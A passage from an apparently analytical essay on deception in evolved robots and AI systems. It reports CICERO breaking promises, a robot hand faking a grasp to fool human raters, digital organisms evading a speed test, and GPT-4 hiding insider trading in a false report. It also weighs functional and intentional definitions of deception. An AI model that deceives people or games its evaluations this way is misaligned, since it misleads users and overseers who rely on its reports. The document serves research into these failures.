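The researchers also tested the role of mutation by cutting its rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Lighting near the food fell by a third, as expected if mutation had been maintaining it. But the light became no less informative, and the robots were no less attracted to it. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food, and a larger crowd that lit up rarely revealed about as much as a smaller crowd that lit up more often. Mutation therefore explains some of the remaining lamp use, but crowding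 at the food seems to matter as much for how informative the light remained.

The blue light was still a weak guide to the food, and a mild tendency to follow it did little harm, so the robots' lasting attraction to it need not be left over from their past. According to Mitri, robots with an attraction of about 0.09 had the best average score, but scores were statistically indistinguishable from that best for attractions between −0.29 and 0.37, a range that included 97.7% of the robots.

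### Hiding food and misdirecting rivals

A robot can benefit from going dark at the food or from lighting up elsewhere, but only lighting up elsewhere gives its rivals false information to act on. Going dark leaves them to search for themselves. A light elsewhere may leave them worse off than no light would, by drawing them away from food they would otherwise have reached.

The controls help to separate withholding information from misdirection. If robots had only withheld information, blue light would have become useless to receivers, and their scores should have resembled those of robots with disabled lamps. Instead, the colonies scored 4.7% lower. Misdirection would explain the difference, but so would robots responding badly to a light that had become nearly meaningless.

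Mitri's thesis favors the second explanation, attributing the loss to the 2.3% of robots that were either strongly attracted to blue light or strongly repelled by it. Their average score was close to zero. If these robots score almost nothing and all the others do as well as the best group, the average falls by a little over 2%, about half of the observed loss. The rest must come from smaller losses among the other robots, and misdirection could have caused some of those.

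The information index can't show whether the food lay toward the blue light or away from it. It measures how well the blue light predicts the food's direction, so it would be just as high if the food reliably lay in the least blue quarter as in the bluest.

In the 2009 experiment, the robots at first flashed their lights at random everywhere, and the flashing then declined more at the food than elsewhere. Much of the light in the rest of the arena could therefore be what remained after robots evolved to go dark at the food. A rival that followed such a light would still go the wrong way, but selection needn't have favored the light because it misled rivals.

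The researchers' wording changed with the evidence. The 2007 paper called the strategy deceptive, but Mitri wrote that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and had concealed information instead. Mitri's later summary of the work, *The evolution of communication in robots*, likewise describes robots that suppressed the cues they had produced by accident. Discover still headlined its report on the 2009 results *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Whether either behavior counts as deception depends on how the word is defined, but the later measurements don't support citing the experiments as a clear case of robots luring rivals away from food.

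### What the design can establish

The experiments are strong evidence that the makeup of the colonies and the rule for choosing parents caused the differences in signaling. Floreano and colleagues varied only these two factors, started every population from random genomes, and repeated each treatment 20 times, so chance or an unnoticed difference between the populations is very unlikely to explain the results.

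*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, a follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, further strengthens the case for relatedness. They used groups of eight robots with room for six at the food, and varied relatedness across five levels by mixing clones from different families. In a group made up of three, three and two clones, for example, a robot that sees another's light has a one in four chance of being its clone, so relatedness is 0.25. They selected robots on individual scores and bred 30 populations at each level.

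More closely related robots signalled more reliably and scored higher. Relatedness made no significant difference to the scores of robots that couldn't see blue light, which suggests that it affected scores through the light signals. Among unrelated robots, those that could see blue light scored lower than those that couldn't. The overall pattern was similar when robots lost 0.04 points for each twentieth of a second they were lit, so it doesn't depend on signalling carrying no penalty. When there was no penalty, relatedness changed where the robots lit up but hardly changed how much they did so in total.

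This is good evidence for part of the regularity claim, because signals that helped receivers became unreliable when the experimenters made the robots' interests diverge. But every treatment used much the same arena, with a single food source that had room for only eight robots in ten or six in eight. Because food was always scarce, the experiments did not test directly whether crowding was what put honest signallers at a disadvantage. Mitri suggests adding more food sources, so that a robot might do best to look for a patch with a moderate number of lights, since a very bright one would probably be full, and says it is unclear how the signals would evolve.

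Receivers also need a reason to pay attention. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of simulated robots that shared a genome and a team score, so their interests did not conflict. Each could send a one-bit signal, and neither could detect the food without driving over it. In the one run where the robots also had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal. Three runs without the compass reached similar scores, but the signal was linked to the food in only one of them. In another, a robot signaled all the time, and in the third the robots did not use the signal. Robots with a compass would probably have ignored misleading signals too, even if their interests had conflicted.

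Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. The simulators in such work model mass, friction and collisions, as Floreano and Keller describe. The 2007 team also ran an evolved controller on real robots and reported the same behavior, but they gave no scores for those robots. Their photograph shows robots lit up around the food, which is the helpful behavior. Researchers measured misleading signals only in simulation.

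That matters because evolution can exploit any simulator error that raises scores. Before starting the experiments, Montes-Gonzalez found and corrected an error in one physics engine, which added about a millimeter to the robots' wheels and made the robots 5% too fast. In earlier work, a signaling system that had evolved in a two-dimensional simulation carried over only partly to a three-dimensional one. Nothing in particular suggests that such an error produced the misplaced blue lights, and the explanation based on crowding doesn't depend on fine physical detail. Still, a full set of trials with the misleading controllers on real robots would be a useful check.

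The gap between these robots and advanced AI is a more serious limit. The robots with lamps all had equally simple networks, so the experiments can't show whether greater capability makes deception more or less common. They also can't show how language or foresight affects deception, because the robots had neither. A more capable sender might wait for its best opportunity to deceive, like the enemy in Sobel's model. A more capable receiver might remember who had misled it, which these robots couldn't do because they had no way to tell one another apart.

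## Where did the reward for misleading come from in other game-playing systems?

Writers on AI deception often cite several other game-playing systems alongside the robots, some of them far more capable. These systems all date from 2022 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but we can still trace where the reward for misleading came from. In some cases, the rules of the game rewarded it. In others, researchers accidentally rewarded it through the measure of success they chose. Meta's CICERO, which negotiated with people in fluent English, played a game that rewards misleading, although its developers tried to make it honest.

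| Source of the reward | System | What it optimized | Could receivers adapt? | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Pluribus, which bluffed at poker | Winnings | Yes | Existence proof |
| Rules of the game | AlphaStar, which feinted in the video game StarCraft II | Winning matches | Yes | Existence proof |
| Rules of the game | Negotiation agents that feigned interest in items | A better deal | Yes, human partners could | Existence proof |
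| Rules of the game, plus a bonus in half the runs | Agents in a hidden-role game | Team score | Yes, they learned too | Evidence against a strong regularity claim |
| Accidental flaw in a test | Digital organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested | Fast copying without deletion | Only when the researcher changed the test | Exploitation claim |
| Accidental flaw in human ratings | A simulated hand that only appeared to grasp | Predicted human approval | In principle, but the trick was invisible to them | Exploitation claim |
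| Rules of the game, despite efforts at honesty | CICERO, which broke promises in Diplomacy | Score for its moves, imitation of people for its messages | Yes, within a game | Existence proof, and partly the exploitation claim |

### Bluffs, feints and hidden roles

Pluribus is a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. A 2023 survey by Park and colleagues describes a hand against five professionals in which Pluribus did not have the best cards but made the kind of large bet that usually means a strong hand, and the others folded. Nobody needed to show such a program how to bluff. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) notes that self-play from scratch, in which a program learns only by playing against itself, was enough for superhuman multiplayer poker.

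Simple arithmetic shows why bluffing pays. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and a player with either an excellent hand or a worthless one bets another 100. An opponent who calls wins 200 against a bluff and loses 100 against the excellent hand, so calling is worthwhile if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If the player never bluffed, opponents would fold to every large bet, and a bluff would then win the pot each time. In equilibrium, a third of these bets are bluffs. As with the fireflies, the false signal works because most such signals are honest. A bet differs from cheap talk because the bluffer loses the chips if somebody calls.

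AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map. Park and colleagues report that it defeated 99.8% of active human players, and that it sent forces to some places as a distraction rather than to attack. It may have learned this tactic from human players, who also feint. Bakhtin and colleagues list AlphaStar among the systems whose developers used imitation of human play to start or guide the reinforcement learning.

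Park and colleagues also describe a Meta team's 2017 negotiation agents, which feigned interest in items they didn't want so they could later appear to compromise by giving them up. The team wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". But the agents were learning to get good deals, and fake concessions help with that.

As with the robots, training rewarded these programs for what they gained from their opponents' mistakes, so the three cases don't help us choose between the regularity claim and the exploitation claim.

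A hidden-role game, in which players conceal which side they are on, seems even better suited to deception. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces one called Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general. One green soldier earns points by harvesting trees and has no stake in what happens to the general. Only the red soldier can see which team the others are on. The soldiers can't send messages, so they can mislead each other only by how they move and shoot.

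The researchers trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. One group received only the game's own rewards. In the other, the red soldier also received a bonus for actions that would hide its role:

bonus = −ln ρ

Here ρ is the factor by which an action should change an observer's belief that the soldier is red. For example, a red soldier might take a step 10% of the time, while an observer unsure of the soldier's role would expect it 20% of the time. Seeing the step should halve the observer's belief that the soldier is red, so ρ is 0.5 and the bonus is about 0.69. An action that doubled the belief would bring a penalty of the same size. The agents had to estimate these quantities, which meant predicting what other soldiers believed about them.

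Red's bonus reduced the average probability that blue soldiers assigned to other players' true roles from 0.707 to 0.617. A blue soldier that knew only its own role and the size of each team would have assigned 0.659, so with the bonus in place, observing the game left blue worse informed than ignoring it would have.

Without the bonus, the red soldier did not learn to deceive, even though its interests were directly opposed to blue's. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have helped less than they expected, or that effective deception may have been hard to learn. The scores somewhat support the second explanation. On a scale from −10 to 10, red averaged −7.21 with the bonus and −8.71 without it, so red could apparently have gained by deceiving but did not learn to do so from the ordinary reward alone. But the gain was small and appeared only at the end of training.

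The green soldier became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that once red learned to pass as green, blue became hostile to soldiers that looked green, so green had to look like something else to survive. A defender of the regularity claim could fairly say that green then had an incentive to mislead, but nobody could have predicted that incentive from the rules. Red's incentive was obvious from the rules but was not enough to produce deception by itself. Whether deception appeared depended on what the other agents had learned and on whether training could find a deceptive strategy. Among these cases, this is the clearest evidence against the view that one can forecast deception by listing conflicts of interest.

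### Rewarding the wrong thing by accident

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of experiments that went in unexpected directions. In one, Charles Ofria was working with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. He wanted to study how they coped with a high mutation rate while keeping them from becoming faster at copying. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

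Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They seemed unable to copy during the test, but copied faster than their parents outside it. The organisms did not need to understand the test. If a mutation happened to stop an organism from copying when it received those inputs, the system would not delete the organism, and any extra speed it had elsewhere could spread through the population.

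Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. Passing even once was probably very valuable, since the system compared mutants with their parents, so a fast organism that passed would raise the speed limit for its offspring. Ofria stopped the increase by tracking speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

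In signaling terms, the receiver was a fixed testing routine that couldn't adapt until Ofria rewrote it. The organisms evolved a way around the first correction, which shows that selection can keep producing a false appearance as long as it is rewarded. But there was no conflict of interest until Ofria introduced the rule that deleted fast copiers. The rule was an experimental control, but it accidentally rewarded organisms for looking slow.

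Many other stories in the collection have the same structure but involve no misleading signal. Simulated creatures bred for speed over the ground grew tall and fell over. GenProg, which repairs software by evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which counted as in order. These examples favor the exploitation claim, because selection exploited whatever flaw the scoring had, and the result misled somebody only when the flaw concerned what an observer could see. We can't infer from them how common such flaws are, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

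In a similar case, the receivers were people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The training method explains how this could happen. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe three processes that run side by side. An agent acts in a simulator. A person sees pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward predictor*, learns to assign rewards that account for those choices. If it assigns total rewards R₁ and R₂ to two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

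e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The agent then learns by reinforcement to get as much predicted reward as it can.

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later post on human feedback, explains that the evaluator saw the hand from only one angle. If a real grasp and a fake one look alike from there, people will choose each equally often over a clip in which the hand misses. Those comparisons won't train the predictor to give the real grasp a higher reward. If a miss has a predicted reward of 0 and both kinds of grasp have 2, the predicted chance that people choose either grasp over the miss is 88%. Reinforcement learning will reward whichever kind of grasp the agent finds first, and moving in front of an object is probably easier than picking it up.

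The method did let receivers adapt, since people kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. Christiano and colleagues found that when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. But continued comparisons don't help when evaluators can't see the trick. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

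The evidence is slight, because OpenAI describes the hand in only a couple of sentences, with an animation and no count of how often the behavior occurred. It still shows that an agent's interests can differ from its evaluators' without anyone intending it. They differed here because the reward depended on how the grasp looked. The same could happen wherever evaluators judge work from an incomplete view.

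### How Meta tried to make CICERO honest

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then everybody submits orders at the same time. A player can rarely make progress alone, so alliances matter. But promises are not binding, and players often lie.

A language model wrote CICERO's messages, and a planner chose its moves. The developers took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further to imitate nearly 13 million messages from human games. The planner predicted what each player would do and chose a good response. It relied on estimates learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behavior. Reinforcement learning therefore shaped the moves but did not directly train the messages.

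Bakhtin and colleagues connected the two parts by training the language model to write messages that fitted a given set of planned orders for CICERO and its conversation partner. This required old messages labeled with the orders they referred to. The orders players gave were unreliable labels because some players had lied in their messages, so the developers trained a separate labeling model on a "truthful" subset of the games. To create this subset, they estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns most likely to do so.

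Only the labeling model used the truthful subset. The model that wrote CICERO's messages still learned from human lies, but the labeling model paired each lie with the orders the lie described, as far as it could infer them. If a player promised support and then attacked, the message would be labeled with the support order. A language model trained on such examples should write an honest message when given an honest plan. Expert players judged 93% of CICERO's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that had neither the plan nor the state of the board. A filter then removed some of the remaining mismatches, catching 65% of them in a small test.

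All this linked a message to what CICERO planned at the moment of sending it. CICERO recomputed its plan after every message it sent or received, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. It chose the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversations. The second term gave CICERO some reason to act as its messages suggested, but not much. Suppose human players would keep a certain promise 90% of the time and make a particular surprise attack 1% of the time. The second term then favors keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. Final scores range from 0 to 1 and average 0.143, so CICERO would attack if it expected to gain more than about a tenth of an average player's score.

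The planner also did not account for much of what a human player would consider before breaking a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model longer-term effects on relationships. CICERO could therefore break a promise because the rules of Diplomacy rewarded a different move, even if it had planned to keep the promise when it sent the message.

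Another of CICERO's filters gave the game's payoffs some influence over which messages it sent. When the choice of message seemed to matter, CICERO compared eight candidates by how well its planned orders would do after the recipient had read each one, and discarded the worst three. This was meant to stop CICERO from revealing an attack to its target, but the same rule would tend to keep a message that gave the target a false sense of security.

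### What the transcripts show

In 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the human average. The developers attributed this to controlling its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues examined the transcripts and found several examples of what they considered clear deception.

In the most serious example, CICERO, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. They are right that CICERO can't have simply made a promise and later changed course. But the language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan, and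 the filter missed about a third of them in testing, so the promise may have been an error that happened to help. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know CICERO's plan when it made the promise.

In other examples, CICERO broke agreements. As France, it accepted a demilitarized zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Constant replanning is enough to explain both cases. The promises may have matched CICERO's plan when it made them, and nothing in the design required it to keep them.

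After a ten-minute outage, a player asked CICERO where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have increased the player's trust. The reply was false, but it more likely came from imitating human players than from strategy. Bakhtin and colleagues had already noticed that the model made up details about its personal life, because human players often chat about theirs. They blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem.

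Meta responded to press coverage by saying that its researchers had trained the models only to play Diplomacy. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued with low confidence that it is unsurprising for a system to learn deception from a game where deception is useful. This explanation fits CICERO's broken promises fairly well, since the game rewarded the moves that broke them. It fits CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend less well, because CICERO had learned to write messages by copying people.

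The examples show that developers can work hard on honesty and still produce a system that misleads people. Meta's methods mostly made CICERO's statements match its current intentions, but Diplomacy players also expect an honest ally to keep its word.

### How often CICERO broke its word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often CICERO misled people, which can't be learned from a handful of striking transcripts. They studied 24 new games between CICERO and human players, who knew that some of their opponents were bots. They converted messages into a formal notation and counted a broken commitment whenever a player promised a move and then gave different orders.

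CICERO broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. By this measure, CICERO was more reliable than the human players. But it also sent about twice as many messages per player. When commitments between copies of CICERO are included, each CICERO player broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each human broke about 1.4.

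These figures are rough. Only about half of the broken commitments the detector flagged were real, and it missed 29% of those the researchers had found by hand. It also looked for specific moves, so it could miss a false offer of alliance, which is close to what happened in the North Sea example. The study therefore doesn't refute Park and colleagues' examples, but it makes it hard to argue that CICERO was unusually treacherous by the game's standards.

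But people marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, though, and correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages between humans. They also adapted to CICERO by lying to it more. Of all the messages people sent, 3.7% were deliberate lies to CICERO and 0.6% were deliberate lies to other humans.

CICERO nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games, and it doesn't seem to have needed deception to win. Its suggestions changed people's moves only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's suggestions to each other. When copies of CICERO played each other, the most useful form of communication gained about 0.2 more supply centers, the territories that decide the game, than random messages did, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing as France rather than Russia gained 2.8 more centers. Jonathan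 May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". If messages contributed so little to winning, the game can't have rewarded misleading ones much.

By 2025 and 2026, much of the research on deception in games had moved to general-purpose language models, which can play many such games without special training for each. Diplomacy research after CICERO has also produced tools to help players detect deception in the messages they receive. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) studies messages in which one player asks another to submit a particular order, and uses CICERO's estimates of future rewards to judge how likely the request is to be deceptive. The estimates that helped CICERO decide when an attack would benefit it can thus help a player spot an offer that would leave them exposed.

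## Does a simple agent that misleads count as deceiving?

Whether the robots or CICERO deceived anyone depends partly on how we define deception. *Functional* definitions depend only on the signal's effect on the receiver and its benefit to the sender. *Intentional* definitions also require the sender to intend the receiver to form a false belief. Three cases help to compare them. In the first, a robot lights its lamp away from the food, and a rival drives toward the light. In the second, Pluribus makes a large bet with a poor hand, and its opponents fold. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the third, an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played an AI investment manager, bought shares after an insider tip, and then concealed the tip in a false report to a fictional boss.

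### Definitions based on effects

*Alignment of Language Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, adapts a definition that Searcy and Nowicki wrote for animals. A signal is deceptive if

- a receiver registers something, Y, from the sender;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
- X is not true.

Pluribus's bluff fits this definition, with the large bet as Y and a strong hand as X. The opponent folds, which would be appropriate if the bet meant a strong hand, but the hand is weak and the fold wins Pluribus the pot. The robot's light also fits, with nearby food as X, provided that a rival follows the light and so leaves the sender more room at the food.

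Kenton and colleagues' only change was to add withholding a signal to Searcy and Nowicki's definition. Searcy and Nowicki had left it out because people mostly applied the idea of deceptive silence to cooperative situations, which most studies of animal signals don't examine. An AI system is supposed to cooperate with its user, so Kenton and colleagues think its silences should count. The change matters for the robots because they mainly evolved to keep their lights off at the food. Under the original wording, only lighting up elsewhere could be deceptive. The revised wording could also cover keeping the lights off, but the reason for the revision hardly applies to unrelated robots competing for space.

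The requirement that the sender benefit separates deception from error. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring an AI system's benefit by its training objective, or by the objective its behavior outside training seems to serve. This is easy for a robot that earns points and for Pluribus, which wins chips, but harder for the trading model. Its false report protected a fictional firm's profits but earned the model no reward, because the experimenters were testing it, not training it. To call the report deceptive, we have to treat the goal in the prompt as the model's own, or assume that training had rewarded similar reports.

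The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, the deceiver doesn't need beliefs or goals, but the target must have false beliefs. A poker player can have false beliefs, but a rival robot whose neural network has thirty connections has them only if we stretch "belief" to include a tendency to drive toward blue light.

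Park and colleagues also argue that current AI systems may really have beliefs and goals. They draw on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of its role in producing behavior, not because of what it is made of. On one version of functionalism, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it explains its behavior well. This standard can be too generous, since it lets Park and colleagues attribute even CICERO's remark about its girlfriend to a goal of winning the game.

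*AI Deception*, a 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues, gives three formal conditions for deception. The receiver's action must actually or potentially benefit the sender. The action must be rational given what the receiver believes. That belief must differ from the sender's, though it need not be false. Chen and colleagues present this definition as a way to avoid attributing intentions to AI, but the last condition still attributes a belief to the sender. We could treat the cards Pluribus holds as its belief, and the tip in the trading model's prompt as that model's belief. For a robot away from the food, the only candidate is a sensor that isn't detecting any.

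Chen and colleagues look for three signs to separate deception from *hallucination*, in which a model produces false content without any strategy behind it. The false signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender more, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does to the sender's advantage. A model that invents a reference and happens to impress a user has made an error, but it is deceiving if it reliably invents references to gain trust. These signs have the advantage of being observable, but the first can appear either because the agent responds to the benefit or because a breeding program keeps the agents that happen to send the signal.

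### When does a signal mislead?

Philosophers who accept a functional definition still disagree about its details. Skyrms proposed that a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. If the sender sends such signals systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense, Skyrms calls it deception. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree that deceptive signals are misleading signals that benefit the sender, but argue that Skyrms's version includes too much. They discuss one of Skyrms's own games, which has three equally likely states. The sender's payoff comes first in each pair:

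| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and a different signal for state 3. A receiver that gets the shared signal does best by taking action 3, which earns it 8 in either state, while action 1 or 2 would earn it 5 on average. If the true state is 2, this is deception under Skyrms's definition. The signal has raised the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, and the sender gets 10 while the receiver gets 8. If the receiver had been fully informed, the sender would have got 2 and the receiver 10.

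Fallis and Lewis use a shell game to object to Skyrms's definition. A ball is under one of three cups, and you lift one and find nothing. The probability for each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, including the wrong one, but nobody has misled you. They conclude that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The same objection applies to the Crawford–Sobel model, where Skyrms's definition would count a vague but true message as deceptive. With a bias of 1/20, a sender that sees 0.25 truthfully reports the middle interval, and the receiver chooses 0.300, which is exactly what the sender wants.

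A bluff is misleading even by the stricter standard. Suppose half of a player's hands are excellent and half are worthless, and the player bets with all the excellent ones and half the worthless ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs, as in equilibrium. When the player bluffs, the opponent lowers the probability they assign to the hand being worthless from 1/2 to 1/3, even though it is worthless. So the bet can mislead an opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs.

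Predatory fireflies are harder to classify. Suppose a male starts with a 90% chance that no female is nearby, an 8% chance that a mate is, and a 2% chance that a predator is. A flash rules out the first possibility, leaving an 80% chance of a mate and a 20% chance of a predator. If a predator sent the flash, the probability of the truth has risen from 2% to 20%. Fallis and Lewis accepted the awkward conclusion that such a flash is not deceptive in equilibrium, though it was when the mimicry began. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they later offered a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead. Since the same two philosophers reached both verdicts on a textbook case, we shouldn't expect biology to supply a settled definition of deception for AI.

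Whether the sender benefits also depends on what we compare its payoff with. In another game from Fallis and Lewis, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms would say it benefits. But it would get 12 from an uninformative signal, so selection would tend to eliminate the misleading one. Fallis and Lewis argue that the benefit has to explain why the sender misleads. The robots' light away from the food may not meet this requirement if it was only a by-product of going dark at the food. That light may not have been misleading either. If blue light generally indicated by then that food was elsewhere, a robot that lit up away from the food was giving accurate information.

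Whether withholding information counts as deception affects what theory can tell us about the limits of deception. Skyrms argued, against Immanuel Kant, that universal deception is possible, using a game in which every signal counts as deceptive and the players have no reason to change. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) replies that these signals only leave the receiver less informed than it could have been. Receivers keep listening because partial information is still useful. So deception can be universal and stable if it includes withholding, and the idea that too much deception drives receivers away applies mainly to signals that do more harm than good. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* proposes another definition, which considers the population in which agents send the signals, but Fallis and Lewis reject that one too.

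In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez accepts that a misleading signal that benefits its sender captures much of what we mean by deception, but points out that such a signal need not exploit the receiver. In the game above, sender and receiver could compromise exactly halfway between the best arrangement for each. One way to do this includes a signal that leads the receiver to take action 3. When the true state is 2, this signal lowers that state's probability from 0.33 to 0.30, so it is misleading even by Fallis and Lewis's standard. Martínez argues that we should judge a signaling arrangement as a whole. We may therefore learn little about whether an AI system is working against its users by counting its deceptive statements.

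### Definitions based on aims

Asking an AI system about its aims won't reliably reveal them, because the answer might also be deceptive. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) sets out a definition that Ward and other colleagues had developed for games represented as causal diagrams, which show what influences what. A sender deceives a receiver about a statement if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the statement, and the sender does not believe it.

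Belief and intention can be defined by behavior. Under these definitions, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, so that it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were certain anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game about war. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the sender knows which. It defends or retreats, and the receiver sees this and decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the receiver only if the sender is weak. The sender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for choosing the action that suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, senders always defend, and receivers attack only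 if they see a retreat. A weak sender therefore gets 2 points by defending and would get 1 by retreating.

If the receiver were certain not to attack, a weak sender would retreat, because it would get 3 by retreating and 2 by defending. This shows that it was defending to prevent an attack. The receiver falsely believes that the sender is strong, since it acts as it would if it had seen strength and would attack if it had seen weakness. The sender does not share that belief, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. The sender therefore meets every condition for deception, even though the game is simple enough to solve by hand.

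A poker program passes a similar test if its bets depend on how it expects opponents to respond. If opponents were going to fold anyway, a small bet would work as well as a large one. The robot fails the test because it would use its lamp in the same way even if its rivals stayed away from the food whatever the lamp did. It has no memory linking its own light to what its rivals do next. Continued breeding among such rivals would change the robots, since hiding the food would no longer benefit them. The breeding process responds to the light's effect on rivals, but an individual robot doesn't.

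*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the test of intention further with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would. By the same reasoning, a salesperson who talks up a product may foresee, but not intend, that the customer will form a false belief.

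To apply this to real systems, Ward and colleagues fix an outcome and observe whether the agent's behavior changes. They discuss agents trained on a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course. Running right had always led the first agent to the coin in training, so both agents would have looked as if they wanted it. Similarly, a misleading signal can help an agent throughout training even if the agent does not aim to mislead anyone.

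They also told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This looks like intention in the required sense. But another test shows how hard it is to change only one thing in a prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added statement, by naming the explosive, may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

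The behavioral test is only guaranteed to give the right answer for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent language models do. But the test doesn't require a sophisticated mind, since even a thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm. The robots fail because they can't respond to the relevant outcome, so a slightly more complex robot that could detect when its rivals were following it might well pass.

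### What a false report can establish

For language models, Shkolnikov breaks the question into steps. A model may produce a misleading output without preferring it. It may prefer the output without being sensitive to the advantage of misleading someone. Even if it is sensitive to that advantage, the strategy may have come from its prompt or training.

Shkolnikov starts with a system that generates a statement by tossing two coins. One coin determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and won't admit it. Anyone judging by the output alone would call this deceitful, but nothing in the system connects the concealment to any advantage. The example is a good objection to simply counting deceptive outputs, but it is less effective against Chen and colleagues, who require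 deceptive signals to become more likely when their payoff is higher.

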